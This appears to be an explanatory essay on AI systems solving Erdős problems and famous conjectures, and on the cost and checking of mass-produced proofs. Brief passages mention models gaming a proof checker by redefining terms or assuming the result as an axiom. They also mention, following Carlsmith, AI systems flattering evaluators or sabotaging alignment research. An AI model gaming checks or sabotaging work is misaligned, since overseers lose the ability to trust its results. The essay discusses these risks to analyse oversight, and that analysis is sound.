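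AI first helped as a search tool. In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, thought that Erdős problem 339 looked too easy to be open. He asked ChatGPT, which pointed him to an existing solution. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, AI had helped to get about 100 problems marked as solved by February 2026, mostly by finding existing solutions. Google's Gemini found one in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose author hadn't known that the remark settled an Erdős problem. A solution to an obscure problem is easy to overlook because it rarely earns a journal article or citations. Somebody had already solved these problems, so they were neither hard nor untried.

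Willems reports in *Erdős problems in the AI era* that the list of Erdős problems had 1,221 entries on 17 October 2026, of which 576 were resolved. Willems counts 177 problems whose status changed to resolved in the previous 13 months, or nearly 14 a month, compared with five to six a month before that. The number of unresolved problems still rose slightly, from 640 to 645, because contributors added new open problems about as fast as old ones were resolved. The October count of resolved problems appears to omit most of a large batch of solutions that OpenAI had just released.

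### What cheap attempts solved

Tao warned in January 2026 that an Erdős problem open for 50 years had not necessarily resisted 50 years of effort, because no one had worked on many of the problems, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*. The problems vary in difficulty by several orders of magnitude, and a long tail of them are little studied and have fairly simple solutions. AI suits these because it can work through hundreds of them without getting bored. Tao estimated that 1% to 2% of the open problems were simple enough for the AI of the time to solve with minimal help. A database of AI attempts showed the same success rate, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*.

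Success rates are usually unknown, because people announce solutions and keep quiet about failures. Four efforts in 2026 disclosed how many problems they had tried:

| Published | Who ran it | Tried | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Google DeepMind | 700 Erdős conjectures | 4, plus 9 old solutions found | 0.6% |
| May | Google DeepMind | 353 Erdős problems | 9 | 2.5% |
| September | Epoch AI, best of five models | 68 difficult Erdős conjectures | 2 | 3% |
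| October | OpenAI | About 4,000 problems across mathematics | About 234 in full | 6% |

The May figure overstates what DeepMind's system achieved. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine solved statements came from seven problems, and that the system had unambiguously resolved four of those. DeepMind put the cost at a few hundred dollars per problem. If each of the 353 attempts cost $300, the run cost about $106,000, or about $26,000 for each of the four resolved problems, which is still less than a university pays a junior researcher for a year.

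When a standard technique solves a problem the first time anyone spends $300 on it, neglect is a good explanation for why the problem had stayed open. Bloom thinks many of the problems that AI solved were like this, because people had forgotten them until his website made them popular, and the solutions were straightforward variations on known methods. But neglect explains only a few per cent of the open problems in the early runs. The rest remained unsolved after a cheap attempt, although a better model might have solved them for the same money.

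Models got much better during 2026, which complicates the experiment. Both the number of attempts (*e*) and the chance that each succeeds (*p*) rose in the earlier formula for the expected wait, 1/(*pe*). Epoch AI's test helps to separate the two effects. Bloom chose its 68 conjectures from the 652 problems then open, for their difficulty and interest. Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300, and had to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two and the other four models solved none. By 29 October people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, many of them through OpenAI's October release, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

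OpenAI had used a stronger, unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) converts this very roughly to between $100 and $1,000. OpenAI therefore spent a similar amount on each problem to Epoch, and most of the improvement probably came from *p*. The comparison is loose, because Epoch's models had to spend part of their budget writing Lean, and OpenAI's average leaves out failed attempts.

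### Famous problems

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs among *n* points on a flat surface that can be exactly one unit apart. In 1946 Erdős guessed that this number grows only slightly faster than *n*, and most mathematicians believed him. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample, using tools from a distant branch of number theory that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. The Cambridge mathematician Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the result to one of the field's top journals without hesitation. Within weeks, Bloom and three colleagues used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture.

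In August OpenAI published solutions to ten problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. It had spent less than $2,000 on each, but Willison (2026) noted that the company did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on and failed to solve. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown confirmed that there had been failures, in a post quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down. That effort used a large swarm of AI agents and reportedly cost millions of dollars, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.

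The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is that the zeta function equals zero only at some easily found points and on a single line, where one coordinate (the real part) is 1/2. The further the other zeros can be from this line, the less regularly the prime numbers may be spaced. In October OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. The usual formula for the number of primes below *x* is therefore wrong by at most roughly *x*^(7/8), or 10^14 when *x* is 10^16. The full hypothesis would reduce this bound to roughly *x*^(1/2), or 10^8.

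On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis. He had developed the proof with Claude, and it is 17 million lines of Lean. Independent experts confirmed it the day after its release.

Mathematicians had been trying to solve that problem for 167 years, so neglect cannot explain why it stayed open. Numerous papers had also addressed the unit distance problem. Even after generations of work on a problem, some combinations of ideas can remain untried. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, said the October proof used many ideas that people had toyed with but had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. This fits Wu's point that on a hard problem, failure is weak evidence against an approach. Keating's first impression of the November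 proof was that it was completely different.

### Why companies chose mathematics

Arrow's theory would predict very little of this investment, because nobody can patent a theorem and few customers need one. Even the $1 million prize for the Riemann hypothesis is small compared with the reported cost of the Navier–Stokes effort.

Mathematical problems are attractive partly because a computer can check the answers. A company can run thousands of attempts and discard the failures without paying an expert to read them. It can also use the checker's results as a reward in training. The check has to be strict because a model might redefine a term so that the conjecture becomes trivially true, or assume the result as an axiom. Epoch's checker therefore compares the statement and every definition it depends on with a trusted copy, then verifies the whole proof again in a separate environment.

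Bloom's list also gave companies a ready-made benchmark. Jared Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that the companies recognized this once the problems were all in one place. OpenAI found its unit distance counterexample while testing a model on a collection of Erdős problems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*.

Companies also gain publicity from solving famous problems. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* noted that Alpöge announced his proof the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. The timing may have been a coincidence, but proving a famous theorem gives investors and customers evidence of a model's ability, which they could not easily judge for themselves. An advisory panel of mathematicians had urged companies not to turn such results into marketing, according to Business Standard's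 *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. Rosenberg had observed that basic research can show customers that a company is competent. A company that proves a theorem captures most of the value of being the one to prove it, even though it captures almost none of the theorem's own value. That reward is largest for problems that outsiders have heard of, which may be why OpenAI spent so much on Navier–Stokes.

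Until May 2026, hobbyists and students using public models, rather than companies, produced most of the new AI solutions to Erdős problems, which surprised Bloom. Two of them, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it a problem was unsolved, and got further when they made the problem sound easier than it was.

### Effects on mathematicians

People can now produce proofs faster than anyone can read them. Bloom says users of his site post papers of 100 to 200 pages that an AI model has written and checked and that no person will ever read. Tao says mathematics is moving from a scarcity of proofs to an abundance, while checking and digesting them lags behind. Lean helps people check proofs but not digest them. Experts confirmed the Riemann proof in a day, but nobody yet fully understands it, according to the Oxford mathematician James Maynard, quoted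 in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

A correct proof may also be a proof of the wrong statement. In late November an 18-year-old student in France launched Left to Solve, a website where volunteers set their AI agents to work on open problems. Within days it reported 2,616 solutions, all checked in Lean. Many settle minor conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences, and some prove statements that were mistranslated into Lean, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*.

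Some specialists have withdrawn, including Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems but has stopped trying because he sees no point now that AI can do it. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) compares mathematicians with professional Go players, who can keep competing with each other however strong the machines become, whereas a theorem needs to be proved only once. Van Doorn, however, collaborates more than ever, simplifying and generalizing proofs that AI has found.

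Tao's larger worry is about problems that somebody is already studying. In September 2026 he wrote that people were mining good open problems like a non-renewable resource (reproduced in Willison, 2026). He said even a rumour that someone was working on a problem could set off a huge AI effort to finish it before the original project had reached its full potential. He feared that mathematicians would stop sharing promising directions, as structural biologists did when races became common. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Alpöge and a colleague had been working on a Navier–Stokes proof when OpenAI released its own, and critics accused the company of bullying them. Alpöge's own announcement in November came before Alessandro Maria Masullo had finished writing up a 900-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Masullo had produced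 the proof without AI and shown it to other mathematicians months earlier, and they are still checking it.

The theory of races gives some support to Tao's fear. In the earlier example of a race for a prize of 100, cutting the cost of an attempt from 10 to 1 would raise the number of entrants from nine to 99, although six would be best. Together they would spend nearly as much as the prize is worth. Real races may be even more wasteful, because copies of the same model tend to repeat each other's attempts.

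### Problems without a reliable check

Most research has nothing like Lean. First Proof, a project that tests AI on unpublished research questions, shows how much expert review mathematics needs without it. In its second round, thirty experts judged 39 written proofs, with two or three referees for each. At that rate, the 722 papers in OpenAI's October release would need about 1,400 to 2,200 reviews.

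Cheap attempts are worth much less when people have to check them. If an attempt costs $300 and 2% of attempts succeed, each solution costs $15,000 as long as a computer can check the attempts for almost nothing. If checking each attempt takes $1,000 of an expert's time, each solution costs $65,000. Even if the attempts were free, each solution would cost $50,000 to find.

An unreliable check is worse than one that takes a lot of effort. Suppose that 2 of every 100 attempts are right and that the checker wrongly accepts 5% of the others. It will pass about seven results, and about five of them will be wrong. Researchers on adversarial examples had a similar problem when weak tests let through one failed defence after another, even though they were not producing thousands of attempts.

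The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers what this means for alignment research in an essay on automating it. He separates work that people can check by experiment or formal proof, such as measuring whether a new training method makes a model fake fewer results, from conceptual work, which they can judge mainly by thinking about it. An example of conceptual work is arguing that a safety measure will still work on a system far more capable than any that exists. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the work that people can check, because they have a good record of evaluating ordinary science. He worries more about conceptual work, since experts already disagree about which existing alignment research is good.

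Carlsmith argues that being able to judge a colleague's conceptual work may not be enough to judge an AI system's. We usually also know something about how a colleague works, including that they are mostly trying to get the right answer. That evidence is harder to get for an AI system, which may have learned to write what its evaluators like or may be deliberately sabotaging the work.

He takes some comfort from companies' commercial reason to invest in better ways of checking work. They want to automate many other kinds of work that are hard to check, including their own research on making models more capable. But a method that is good enough for a business report may not be good enough for a safety argument, on which far more depends. Better methods may also come too late if AI is already improving itself quickly by then. And a developer with a reliable automated researcher could still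 give it too little computing power, as OpenAI reportedly did with its human alignment team.

The record in mathematics supports the optimistic half of his argument. With a reliable check, AI went from finding forgotten proofs to proving the Riemann hypothesis in 13 months. The record also suggests that people can extend the range of problems they can check. Earlier benchmarks of open problems accepted only answers that a program could test directly, such as a particular graph or formula, which ruled out most of mathematics. Lean can handle any conjecture that its users can state precisely, but they first had to build a large shared library of definitions. Someone who wants AI to work on a neglected problem might therefore do better to pay for a way to check answers than for more attempts.

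Conceptual alignment research is far from having such a library, because researchers do not agree on definitions of its main terms. Carlsmith proposes starting with the part that people can already check. Automated researchers would run large numbers of experiments on methods for supervising AI and detecting deception, and people would then use the best of those methods to judge the conceptual work. The plan depends on scalable oversight, which researchers have so far tested mostly on questions with known answers.
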